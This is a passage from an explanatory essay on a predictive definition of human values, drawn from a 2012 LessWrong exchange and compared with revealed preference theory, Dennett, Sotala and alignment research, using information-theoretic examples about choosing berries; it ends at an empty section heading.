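# Defining a person's values as the information needed to predict their preferences

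## The proposal and the ideas it uses

Under a predictive definition of values, a person's values are the information an observer would need to predict that person's preferences. The observer must predict the person's choices correctly, even when circumstances change, but doesn't need to share the person's values, approve of them or know where they came from. Other definitions start from the principles a person would endorse, or from some state of their brain.

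One compact version of the proposal comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The thread is under *Intelligence Explosion vs. Co-operative Explosion*, a post that Kaj Sotala published on 16 April 2012. (His name and the date appear in the list of posts that accompanies *[META] Alternatives to rot13 and karma sinks* (2012), another LessWrong post.) Two commenters were arguing over whether anybody can copy a person's values. One of them set out what such a copy would have to do, to show how far off it was. It was a passing remark, and neither commenter built a theory on it.

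### How the argument began

Sotala wrote about cooperation. The parts of a living cell survive or die with it, so they work to keep it alive, whereas the employees of a failing company can find other jobs and also look after their own interests. He worried about future groups that would be more like the cell than the company, such as artificial intelligences that copy themselves, or many copies of one human mind running as software. The members of such a group might all want the same thing.

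The economist Robin Hanson had argued that the benefit of sharing values was far from obvious. He observed that successful organisations enforce shared values within a team or a firm but much less across a nation, and that people can coordinate their actions without wanting the same things. He also doubted that the values in a large mind can be cleanly separated from the rest of it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the forum, disagreed. His intuition was that high-fidelity value sharing, of the kind that copying whole minds would allow, would be a major breakthrough rather than the incremental improvement Hanson's argument implied.

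A more optimistic commenter replied that high-fidelity copying already exists, because computers can exactly copy anything that people can represent as digital information, including values. The commenter thought the hard part was getting people to "install" the values, because people tend to reject other people's values as attempts at manipulation.

The commenter who later proposed the definition had never heard of anyone representing values digitally. The closest things the proposer could think of were speech, writing, art and behaviour, through which people express some of their values in a form that others can take in. People often fail to take them in, as the optimist had said, but the proposer pointed out that the cause is hard to isolate. The listener may be defensive, the message may lack something essential, or the listener may have no good way of absorbing it. If a sermon leaves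 a congregation unmoved, for example, the listeners may have been stubborn or the sermon may have been a poor record of what the preacher cares about, and their reaction doesn't show which.

### From a sentence about berries to a definition

The optimist suspected that the two of them meant different things by "values". The values the optimist had in mind were fairly simple to write down, and legal codes and religious traditions already contain many of them. The rest of the exchange depended on one example. Somebody who types "I like mulberries more than blackberries" has put information about their values into digital form. A reader can use it to predict what that person will do when offered various foods, without coming to like mulberries.

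The optimist brought prediction into the argument as evidence that the sentence was good enough. This was useful because someone who only wants to predict another person's choices has no reason to resist that person's values, so a listener's resistance to manipulation can't explain a failed prediction.

The proposer answered that the sentence was "not even close" to a high-fidelity copy of their preferences between the two fruits, since nobody could reconstruct those preferences from it. The optimist conceded that the sentence was not a copy of what was in the proposer's mind, which might also contain encyclopedic facts about berries, but maintained that it was still value information. The optimist also argued that values are not mysterious, because they are just what people want, and that the world has a huge amount of data about what people want, enough for quite good predictions under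 controlled conditions.

The proposer agreed that values are not mysterious and adopted prediction, which the optimist had brought up, as the standard to meet. Capturing a person's value information about two things, X and Y, means capturing what someone else must know to "accurately and reliably predict" that person's preferences between them under a wide range of conditions.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another in a stated condition. The *condition* is the circumstances of the choice, including what the options are for, what they cost and how the question is asked. For example, "Ruth prefers mulberries" is incomplete because it leaves out the alternative and the condition. A complete preference would be "Ruth prefers mulberries to raspberries when she is offered a free bowl of each after dinner." The "somebody else" in the formula is the *predictor*, the person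 or program that uses the information to forecast what Ruth would prefer.

The formula as a whole is an *operational definition*, which fixes the meaning of a term by naming the test that settles whether the term applies. Mineralogists define hardness this way. One stone is harder than another if it scratches the other, and a geology student can check this without any theory of crystals. For values, the test consists of questions about what Ruth would choose. A file about Ruth captures her values on a matter if it enables a predictor to answer those questions correctly, whether it contains prose, numbers or a wiring diagram of her brain. Being true and well written is not enough if the predictor still gets the answers wrong.

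The proposer gave no figures for how wide the range of conditions must be or how often a reliable predictor may be wrong. Without them, two people could accept the formula and still disagree about whether a given file meets it.

### Putting the sentence to the test

The proposer gave an open-ended list of test questions. A high-fidelity copy of their values, together with a suitable encyclopedia of berries, would let someone predict which berry they would rather eat with chocolate ice cream, spread as jam on rye bread, use to decorate a cake, or receive a pint of as a gift. It would also let someone predict how many pints of one berry they would trade for a pint of another.

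The proposer thought the optimist's sentence clearly fails these tests and did not go through them. They are worth going through because the sentence fails in more than one way. Suppose the sentence is true of Ruth, who likes mulberries more than blackberries and has told a friend so. The friend is the predictor and has no other information.

The first case is fruit with chocolate ice cream. Ruth likes mulberries because they are mild and sweet, but the ice cream is already sweet. Some people in her position would want the sharper blackberry with it, and others would still want the mulberry. The sentence gives the friend no evidence either way, so the friend can only assume that Ruth's ranking of the plain fruit carries over to the combination.

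Ruth's choice between blackberry and mulberry jam on rye bread is harder to predict. She dislikes hard seeds between her teeth, which counts against blackberry jam. She also dislikes jam that tastes of little except sugar, which counts against mulberry. The friend would need to know about both dislikes, which of them is stronger, and some facts about how cooking changes each fruit.

Flavour may hardly matter when decorating a cake. Blackberries are plump and glossy and stay in place, while ripe mulberries are soft and leak a purple juice that stains icing. A person can prefer the taste of mulberries and still choose blackberries every time they decorate a cake. The sentence is about liking, which most readers will take to mean liking to eat.

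Whether a pint of mulberries is a good gift for Ruth depends on her situation as much as on her tastes. Mulberries bruise easily and shops seldom stock them, so a pint is usually a treat. But if she has a mulberry tree behind her house and has spent the week scraping fruit off the path, the gift would seem more like a joke, even though she likes the berries just as much.

Suppose Ruth chooses mulberries with the ice cream, blackberries for the jam, blackberries on the cake and mulberries as the gift. The friend, relying on the sentence, predicts mulberries every time and is right twice, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average. If Ruth had chosen mulberries all four times, every prediction would have been right, but the friend couldn't have known beforehand that the sentence would hold for the cake. The proposer wanted predictions to be reliable as well as accurate, and these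 would have been accurate only by luck.

The sentence also doesn't give the rate of exchange. Each of the other four questions has two possible answers, and the sentence at least picks one. The answer to this question is a quantity, and "more than" is not a quantity. If Ruth is choosing fruit to eat plain, the friend can infer that she would refuse to trade a pint of mulberries for a pint of blackberries, but not whether she would accept a pint and a half, or three pints. The sentence would be true whether she wanted slightly more than a pint or a whole bucket. There probably isn't a single rate, either. With five pints of mulberries going soft on the counter, she might trade one for two pints of blackberries, but she might want four for the last pint in the house. The friend needs a schedule that gives a rate for every amount Ruth might have.

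Under the predictive definition, one line is enough to describe some people's values. The proposer mentioned someone who likes blackberries and hates mulberries, and set that case aside as "degenerate", meaning so simple that it tests nothing. A predictor who knows that the person hates mulberries can answer nearly every question on the list, including the one about the exchange rate, since the person wouldn't trade a single blackberry for any number of mulberries. The question about the cake might still be hard to answer if the person is baking for guests. How much a predictor needs to know depends on how much the person's preferences shift from one condition to the next, and most people's preferences about most things shift a good deal.

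### A unit for what the predictor learns

The proposer ended the list by challenging the optimist to name anyone who had made a copy of this quality, for any pair of things where the answer was not degenerate. The optimist knew of no one, but explained that the claim had never been about complete extraction, only that people can extract some value information and then copy it perfectly well. The optimist thought that revealed preferences, the economists' term for the rankings that a person's actual choices imply, could be a good source of this information, but preferred not to quantify how good.

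The standard unit of surprise and information is the *bit*. If a predictor gives an outcome the probability *p* and the outcome then occurs, the predictor's surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. In the example of the two bowls after dinner, if the friend has no idea which one Ruth will take, the friend gives each a probability of one half. The surprise is then log₂ 2, or one bit, whichever she picks. If Ruth first mentions that she likes mulberries more than blackberries, the friend becomes certain that she will take the mulberries. When she does, the surprise is log₂ 1, or zero. The friend has gained one bit of information by going from an even guess between two options to certainty.

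*Predictive information* is this gain averaged over a person's choices, that is, how much the predictor's average surprise falls once the predictor has the information. It depends on both the predictor and the information. Another friend, who has watched Ruth eat berries for years, would gain nothing from hearing the same sentence.

In these terms, both commenters had a point. The optimist's sentence gives one bit of information to someone who knows nothing about Ruth and is about to offer her two bowls. One bit is all there is to learn about that choice, but the sentence may give no information about the cake.

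### Where the two commenters ended

The proposer granted that people can copy whatever they know how to encode, but said they do not yet know how to encode values. The reason given was that values are complicated, not that they are some ethereal essence. The proposer then restated the definition more loosely, describing values as the stuff that informs our revealed preferences and in principle allows an observer to predict them. This version adds the word "informs", which excludes some information that is useful for prediction. A stack of grocery receipts might let an observer predict Ruth's choices very well, but something in her head, not the receipts, informs those choices. The proposer did not address this difference and sided with Wei Dai, reasoning that high-fidelity value sharing would mean a breakthrough in understanding human psychology and in the ability to engineer it.

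The optimist thought this overstated the gap. An observer can watch what people choose and also ask them what they want, and the two methods together "work quite well". In 2012, nobody could build a machine that optimises for the values discovered this way. The optimist agreed that something was missing, but said it was mostly not value information. For example, computers were bad at inductive inference, which means drawing general conclusions from particular cases.

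At this point the proposer suspected that the two no longer disagreed. Both accepted that a person's brain holds additional information, about berries for example, that goes into the judgments people express through choices and spoken answers. Nobody yet knew how to encode it. The proposer did not really care whether it was called "value information", and had pressed the point only because the optimist had seemed to claim that people could encode it in practice.

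The proposer had already used the name in both a wider and a narrower sense. In giving the definition, they conceded that a large part of what the predictor needs is encyclopedic knowledge, so the value information includes facts about berries. One paragraph later, in the berry tests, the copy of their values works "in conjunction with" an encyclopedia, so those facts are separate from the value information. If Ruth learns that mulberries stain icing and changes her mind about the cake, her value information has changed in the wider sense but not in the narrower one. The two commenters could leave this unsettled because they had been arguing about what anyone was able to encode, and they had come to agree on that.

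## Choosing between a definition by prediction and a definition by inner workings

The proposer's two wordings in the 2012 exchange amount to two definitions. The earlier wording gives a *predictive definition*, because it describes what an observer has to know to predict Ruth's preferences. The later one gives a *causal definition*, because it describes something inside Ruth that causes her choices. The difference usually doesn't matter, since a good way to predict people's preferences is to find out what motivates them.

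The choice of definition can matter when two people choose alike for different reasons. Joan and Peter both refuse meat, Joan because she cares about the animals and Peter because meat disgusts him. A waiter needs the same fact about each of them to predict their orders. They therefore seem to share a value under the predictive definition, though they don't under the causal one. But the waiter has seen them in very few conditions. If he offered them a steak grown from cells in a vat, Joan might eat it, while Peter would still refuse. The proposer asked for predictions under a wide range of conditions, and different motives usually lead to different choices somewhere in that range.

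The two definitions would disagree permanently only if Joan and Peter made the same choices in every condition. Suppose Peter has no feelings about meat, but he promised his sister that he would always eat as Joan does, and he keeps his promises. Any information that predicts Joan's food choices now predicts Peter's too. Most people would still say that Joan cares about animals and Peter cares about keeping his word, but someone who accepts only the predictive definition has no grounds for saying so. An example like this has to be contrived, and even here their choices could diverge if the sister offered to release Peter from his promise.

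A more ordinary problem is that the definition by prediction can give one person different values for different observers. Suppose Ruth is going out to dinner, and her sister and her new lodger each try to guess what she will order. The sister, who has eaten with her for thirty years, needs to know only which restaurant it is. The lodger also needs to know that Ruth loves garlic, can't digest cream and never spends more than twenty dollars. If Ruth's values are the information an observer would need, she has a short list of values when her sister is the observer and a longer one when the lodger is, though Ruth herself is the same. One remedy is to define her values as the information needed by a standard observer, who understands people in general but has never heard of Ruth. But someone has to choose the standard observer, and no fact about Ruth determines that choice.

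### The case for prediction

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases themselves, so that preference could be defined without reference to a person's inner workings. His approach, which became known as *revealed preference theory*, rests on a consistency condition. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B is affordable should not buy B at another time when A is affordable.

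Suppose coffee costs $4 a packet and tea costs $2. A shopper spends $12 on basket A, which holds two packets of each. Basket B, with one coffee and three teas, would have cost $10, so the shopper chose A when they could have bought B. The next week coffee falls to $2 and both baskets cost $8. If the shopper now buys B, they have broken the condition. If coffee had instead risen to $5, B would cost $11 and A would cost $14, so a shopper who spent $11 on B would still meet the condition. An economist can check this from receipts, and can forecast what consistent shoppers will do at new prices, without any opinion on whether coffee makes them happy.

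In the strictest version of the theory, a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. The 2012 proposal is less strict because it allows values to be something other than a list of choices.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended prediction as a test for the mind in general. In *True Believers* (1981), he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, as people do with alarm clocks. The third, which he called the intentional strategy, is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires,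 and that there is nothing more to having them. Desires are close enough to values for the argument to carry over, although Dennett was not writing about values.

An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on furniture. One could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by crediting it with a strong wish to stay where it is. Dennett excluded the lectern because crediting it with the wish does not help anyone predict its behaviour, since everybody already knew it would not move. In the terms used for Ruth's two bowls of berries, the wish provides zero bits of predictive information.

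Robert Nozick raised a harder objection to Dennett's view. Imagine Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without needing to know what anyone wants. If desires are whatever helps an observer predict, people seem to have no desires as far as the Martians are concerned. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers, but they would not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

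Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both hear a Mrs Gardner telephone her husband and tell him that he may bring his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car carrying two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. An observer can choose whether to use the intentional strategy, but how well it works is a fact about the Gardners.

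This helps with the example of Ruth's dinner. The sister and the lodger need to hear different things because only the sister has already noticed a pattern in Ruth's choices. The pattern existed before the lodger heard about it, and both of them could use it.

Dennett defined a pattern more exactly in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. A pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found it. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists.

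Dennett also accepted a consequence that many people will find hard to believe. Two observers, Brown and Jones, each have a compact account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well over the years, but they make different errors. Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of his expected errors, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which account described her real state of mind. A bookmaker could tolerate that, but it's a serious gap for Ella's family, who want to know what she cared about. The gap comes from treating success in prediction as all there is to find.

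### The case for inner causes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Suppose a walker who wants to reach a lake takes the left-hand path at a fork because she believes it goes there, but it actually goes to a quarry. An observer who infers her preference from her choice alone will conclude that she prefers quarries to lakes. The same choice would also fit a walker who hates lakes and thinks she is avoiding one. Since one choice fits many combinations of belief and preference, Hausman concluded that a preference can't simply be a pattern in choices.

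The philosopher Johanna Thoma replied in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that the objection shows only that economists must mention mental states when they describe the options. On this reply, the walker chose between a path she believed led to the lake and a path she believed led elsewhere. With the options described this way, her preference can still be defined by which one she picks. Thoma called this a limited form of mentalism, the view that mental states are real and belong in economic theory, and held that the main reasons for studying revealed preference survive it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that till receipts are no longer enough, because they don't record what the shopper thought she was buying.

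Hausman's objection is less damaging to the 2012 proposal than to strict revealed preference theory, because the proposal allows a predictor to take into account that the walker's map is wrong. But the objection does show that the predictor's information includes the walker's beliefs as well as her wants, and the two need to be separated.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List made a broader case for mental states in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). Physicists accept that electrons exist, though nobody can see one, because their best theories use electrons to explain what people do see. Dietrich and List argued that, by the same standard, economists should accept that people have beliefs and preferences if the best explanations of choices mention them. On this view, a preference is distinct from the choices that are evidence for it. Dietrich and List also rejected the idea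 that explanations in terms of brain processes should replace explanations in terms of what people believe and want.

A pattern in choices also seems a poor explanation of those choices. If "Ruth prefers tea" only means that Ruth picks tea, it doesn't explain why she picked tea this morning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh responded to this objection in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), along with the objection that a good scientific theory should identify causes and revealed preference theory identifies none. She argued that both objections depend on a view of explanation that economists can reject. On the *unificationist* view she recommended, scientists explain a fact by fitting it into a pattern that covers many other facts. "Ruth prefers tea" then does explain this morning's choice in a sense, because the same short description also covers the tea she picked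 last week and the tea she ordered on holiday. This explanation won't satisfy people who want to know what is going on inside Ruth when she chooses.

Even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to study inner workings, as an experiment on rats shows. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes and avoid them, but when their bodies run short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Someone with a complete record of a rat's past choices, in which it always avoided salt, would wrongly expect it to avoid salt again. They would predict correctly if they also knew that the brain works out the appeal of salt afresh from the state of the body. When conditions vary a lot, the causal and predictive definitions therefore lead to much the same research. They still differ on whether "values" means the cause itself or the cause is only a good way of getting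 predictions.

### Four accounts of what to look for inside

The salt experiment comes from *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), a paper by Kaj Sotala, who also wrote the post where the 2012 exchange took place. He was looking for a definition that could help people build an AI system that learns human values. He thought the usual concept of preference was too much of a black box, because it maps the state of a person and the world to a decision and lets people ignore what happens in between.

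Sotala took his alternative from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. A *reward* is what the agent receives now, and the *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A hungry man outside a bakery with money in his pocket has received no reward yet, but his situation has high value. Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has found reward before, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records the value of these situations at least partly through the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with each concept. If somebody has been attacked in a street, the fear can spread from the street to the idea of walking there.

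As support, he described a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari video games. Researchers found that, in Space Invaders, it represented situations with similar expected scores in similar ways, even when they looked different on the screen. This shows that a learner of this type can form something like the concepts in his definition, but it is weaker evidence that people's values are such concepts.

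Neuroscience doesn't settle whether the account should focus on wanting or liking, which depend on separate processes in the brain and can each occur without the other. Sotala focused on liking because he felt intuitively that it is closer to what matters to people, though he called this a preliminary conjecture. Focusing on wanting would often give better predictions, since a smoker who still craves cigarettes will light one even if he no longer enjoys them.

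People who discuss human values often mean something simpler, either everything a person wants or what the person would say if asked about their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. Imagine two brothers who both smoke and both say they want to stop. One succeeds and the other smokes until he dies. If values are what each brother would name, the two have the same values about smoking. If values are everything each brother wants, the one who keeps smoking wants both to smoke and to quit, and describing his values requires finding out how strong each want is. A predictor would also need that information, because the brothers say the same thing but behave differently.

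Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a definition between the two in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They define a value as what a person attends to when choosing, provided that the person finds it worth attending to for itself and not just as a means to something else. Under this definition, two mothers might pick the same school but have different values, if one watched how the children treat each other at lunch and the other studied the exam results. This version of the causal definition uses something people can report, and Klingefjord and his colleagues used a chatbot to interview people and write up what they attend to on short cards. Such reports rely on people noticing what guides them, and a mother may sincerely describe the lunch hall when the exam results decided her choice.

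*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough critique of using preferences to stand in for values. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, which they often represent as preferences that a system can learn and then satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People construct their preferences from reasons, and those reasons involve concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe a thing and judge it.

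They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each concept that applies, then weighs the results against each other if possible, and finally acts on the outcome. The weighing can fail. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country where poverty is a serious risk and moving to one that offers material security without political freedom. This person may rank neither option above the other and also deny that the two are equally good.

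That is awkward for the 2012 definition, which assumes that there is a preference to predict. If the emigrant has to buy a ticket by Friday, they will choose, and a predictor may get the choice right. But it will have predicted a ranking that the emigrant didn't have on Thursday. A defender of the definition could answer by allowing the predictor to say "cannot rank them", so that it can predict the emigrant's hesitation too.

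Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to know how someone's preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse. This requires more than prediction. A friend could correctly predict that the brother who smokes will have another cigarette, but the brother would not endorse that choice.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

Most of the alignment papers in one review don't choose among these definitions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90 per cent treated values as measurable and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, while 9 per cent based values on principles.

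The 79 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because the two reviewers who read each paper agreed on whether it defined values only 75.1 per cent of the time. If both had answered "no" at random to 79 per cent of the papers, they would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They agreed more often, 85.5 per cent of the time, on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles.

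The group began with four influential papers about training AI systems on human feedback, then gathered papers that cited them. Researchers who cite work on learning from people's preferences are likely to use preferences themselves, so the share in alignment research as a whole could be lower than 82 per cent.

Smart and colleagues argue that a researcher who trains a system to satisfy preferences has adopted a theory of value, even if the paper doesn't state it. In that theory, each person's values are fixed, individual and reducible to a single quantity that the person tries to maximise. This criticism applies to much of the work they reviewed, but not to the predictive definition as such, because the information used to predict Ruth's preferences can include that she changes her mind in winter, or that she follows her mother's customs at funerals but no one's customs at weddings.

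### A table of every answer

An extreme kind of file would be a table that lists every question anyone could ask Ruth about what she would prefer, in every condition, with her answer next to it. The two definitions differ on whether this table contains her values.

Such a table would be very large. With 1,000 things to choose between, there are 499,500 pairs. If a condition consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether Ruth is hungry and whether she has guests, there are 1,048,576 conditions. The table would then hold about 524 billion answers. They would fit on a cheap memory stick at one bit each, but Ruth would need more than 16,000 years to supply them at one a second. Adding ten more facts to the condition would multiply both the storage and the time by 1,024.

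For a strict revealed preference theorist, the table is a complete account of Ruth's preferences. It also passes the proposer's test, because an observer can use it to look up which jam she would spread on rye bread. It fails the causal definition because it has no influence on what Ruth chooses. It also fails Sotala's definition, because nothing in it has the feelings that make a situation attractive or unpleasant.

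The table does surprisingly well if values are what a person would name when asked. One of its rows could contain the question "What are your deepest values?" and Ruth's answer, though that row would be hard to find among billions about minor preferences, such as which jam she likes. For Klingefjord and his colleagues, the table would likewise need rows on what Ruth attends to, not only on which school she chooses.

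Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered a similar table, a bare list of comparisons between possible courses of events, and objected that it would take up enormous space and give almost no guidance in a new situation. The second objection is decisive against any table that somebody could actually compile. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, landowners could in theory have sued every airline that crossed their fields. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A table of preferences about land from 1890 would have included "ownership extends upwards without limit", but nothing about how much people would care about the rule once they could fly. Someone who knew why landowners wanted the rule, for example to keep neighbours from building over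 their gardens, could have made a decent guess.

The objection about new situations does not apply to a complete table, because such a table already has a row for every situation, including those involving aeroplanes. But nobody in 1890 could have filled in the rows about aeroplanes without asking people to imagine them or having some other way to work out what people would say. Whoever compiled the table would already need the sort of information it was meant to provide.

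Dennett's picture of 900 dots suggests that the table contains Ruth's values only if her answers follow a pattern. If they do, a description much shorter than the table will reproduce most of them, perhaps "she buys the cheapest unless there are guests, and then she buys what her mother would have bought". Her values are then in the table as the bars are in the full list of dots, and a reader has to find them. If no shorter description exists, her preferences are as random as the picture without a pattern, and it would be natural to say that she has billions of preferences but no values.

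One could build this into the predictive definition by counting a description as value information only if it is far shorter than the list of answers it predicts. This excludes the table and admits the one-line description of a person who hates mulberries. It also gives predictors a reason to write down motives, since "minds about the animals" is shorter than a list of every dish Joan refuses. But it doesn't guarantee that those motives are the real ones, because the shortest description of Peter's eating is still a description of Joan's.

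In a further version of the case, a robot contains the table and acts by looking up what Ruth would do. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that behaviour alone can't show intelligence. By the criterion in *True Believers*, the robot would have beliefs and desires, since the intentional strategy would predict it as well as it predicts Ruth. Dennett did not discuss this robot, but he argued that his criterion severely limits what can be inside a believer. A machine's complexity tends to grow far faster than the number of situations it must handle, and a brain is small and quick, so any real machine that behaved like Ruth would have to represent the world compactly. This makes the robot impossible to build in practice, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that the robot, if it did exist, would have Ruth's preferences and care about nothing.

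Each definition suits a different job. A shop forecasting next month's coffee sales can rely on revealed preference. Sotala's account would help an engineer decide where a learning system should look for values and what might change them. An account like Klingefjord's is useful when Ruth has to read the file and say whether she recognises herself in it, since she could hardly read billions of rows. If her brother asks for help to stop smoking, his friends should pay attention to the values he names, though anyone predicting his behaviour should account for his cravings.

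The predictive definition has an advantage over the others for judging whether somebody has captured Ruth's values, because the same questions can test any file on her, whichever account of values its author holds. But the definition needs a standard observer and a preference for short descriptions, and even then it can't distinguish Joan from Peter. Someone deciding which of them to thank for caring about animals would need the causal definition.

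## Separating values from background knowledge

The proposer used "value information" in two senses, one that includes the contents of a "suitable encyclopedia" and one that doesn't, so anyone writing down a person's values has to choose between them. If the encyclopedia counts, a file on Ruth's values is mostly botany and nearly the same as the file on someone with the opposite tastes. If it doesn't count, somebody has to sort what the predictor needs into information about Ruth and information about berries. Successful predictions don't show how to sort it, because either kind can be useless without the other.

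### A guest who wants tart berries or sweet ones

At dinner, Amir will choose between a bowl of mulberries and a bowl of blackberries. He cares only about tartness, but his host doesn't know whether he prefers the tarter berry or the sweeter one. She also doesn't know which berry is tarter, because she has never tasted either. She gives even odds on both questions and treats them as independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a probability of one quarter.

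| What Amir wants | Which berry is tarter | What Amir chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The tarter berry | Mulberry | Mulberries |
| The tarter berry | Blackberry | Blackberries |
| The sweeter berry | Mulberry | Blackberries |
| The sweeter berry | Blackberry | Mulberries |

Amir chooses mulberries in two of the four cases, so the host starts with even odds and an expected surprise of one bit. If a friend tells her only that he wants the tarter berry, two cases remain, and he takes mulberries in one and blackberries in the other. Her odds are still even, so she has gained zero bits. The same is true if she learns only that mulberries are tarter, which leaves the first and third rows. If she learns both facts, only one row remains and she can predict his choice with certainty, so she has gained one bit.

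The *chain rule* for information describes how such gains add up. The information in two pieces of news is what the first provides, plus what the second adds for someone who already has the first. Write C for Amir's choice, W for what he wants and F for the fact about berries. I(C; W) is the predictive information that W gives about C, and I(C; F | W) is what F adds for someone who knows W. The host can then do the sum in either order:

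I(C; W, F) = I(C; W) + I(C; F | W) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

I(C; W, F) = I(C; F) + I(C; W | F) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

She gains the whole bit from whichever piece of information she learns second. If she reads about berries in the afternoon and hears about Amir's taste when he arrives, she gains the bit from hearing about his taste. If she hears about his taste first, she gains nothing until she reads about berries in the book. Averaging the two orders would credit each piece with half a bit, but that is only an accounting convention and wouldn't help her predict anything.

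Even odds are an extreme case. The more the host knows about the berries, the more she learns from being told what Amir wants. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that blackberries are tarter, and that people as sure as she is are right nine times out of ten. If she hears that Amir wants the tarter berry, she can predict with 90 per cent confidence that he will prefer blackberries. Her average surprise falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so she has gained about 0.53 bits. She would gain about 0.92 bits if she were 99 per cent sure, and the full bit if she were certain.

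The definition therefore has to state what the receiver already knows. The amount of information needed to predict Amir's preferences is definite only once that knowledge is specified, for example as the contents of a good book on fruit. The standard observer, who has never heard of the person being described, also needs background knowledge, and someone has to choose what it includes. If it included an encyclopedia entry on Amir's tastes, a description of his values would add nothing, so *background knowledge* must be limited to facts about the options and the world that are not about what this person wants.

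That rule still leaves room for choice. If the library includes a psychology textbook that reports how most people feel about seeds between their teeth, the file on Ruth needs to mention seeds only if her feelings about them are unusual. Files written for this library would record how people differ, so someone with average tastes would get a very short file, though they might care about their breakfast as much as anyone else. A reader without the textbook, such as one of the Martians who predict people from the motions of particles, would need the file to say that Ruth prefers to avoid pain.

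### What Amir believes about berries

Suppose now that blackberries are tarter than mulberries, but Amir, who wants the tarter berry, believes the opposite and takes the mulberries. His host, who has an accurate file on his taste and an accurate encyclopedia, has put 99 per cent on blackberries. Her surprise is log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If she had known nothing, she would have put 50 per cent on each berry and her surprise would have been one bit, so the accurate information made her prediction worse.

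Predicting which of the two berries Amir will take requires knowing what he believes about them. Predicting which he would take if he knew the facts requires those facts instead of his beliefs. The proposer's phrase "suitable encyclopedia" covers both kinds of information. An encyclopedia suitable for predicting his actual choices would contain his beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and would describe Amir as much as a list of his tastes would. An encyclopedia suitable for predicting his informed choices would contain the facts. Whether his actual or informed choices are better evidence of his values is a separate question.

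A host who expects Amir more than once needs to know both what he believes about the berries and what is true of them. His belief explains why he chooses the mulberries at the first dinner. The facts explain why one mouthful will probably correct him, so that he takes the blackberries next week.

An observer can't easily tell a person's beliefs from their wants, as the example of the walker who took the wrong path to the lake showed. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a post about effective altruists deciding what to fund, gives a numerical example. April has come to think that research on making AI safe has a 10 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn gives the research only a 0.001 per cent chance, but new moral arguments have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each multiplies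 the chance by the benefit and gets one billion lives, so they make the same funding decisions, even though April changed a belief and Autumn changed her values.

More conditions would separate them. Suppose somebody announces a new approach, and both women accept that it has a 1 per cent chance of success. April would then value it at 100 million lives and Autumn at one trillion. If a rival charity was expected to save 500 million, April would give to the charity and Autumn to the new approach. The proposer's demand for a wide range of conditions helps because, in some of those conditions, people can share the same beliefs but want different things.

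The host could also offer Amir a choice of two bets, one paying ten dollars if mulberries turn out to be tarter and the other paying ten dollars if blackberries do. He takes the first, which reveals that he thinks mulberries are more likely to be tarter, without involving his taste in fruit. But this assumes that ten dollars is worth the same to him either way. He might instead think the odds are even but have more use for money if mulberries are tarter. That is implausible for berries, but less so for a bet on whether he will fall ill, since illness changes how useful money is to him.

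Results in decision theory can separate values from background knowledge in general and recover one set of values from an agent's choices, but they require far more choices than anyone makes. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, gives the example of a theorem by Leonard Savage. It requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including combinations that make no sense and that nobody could face.

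### Whether the split is real

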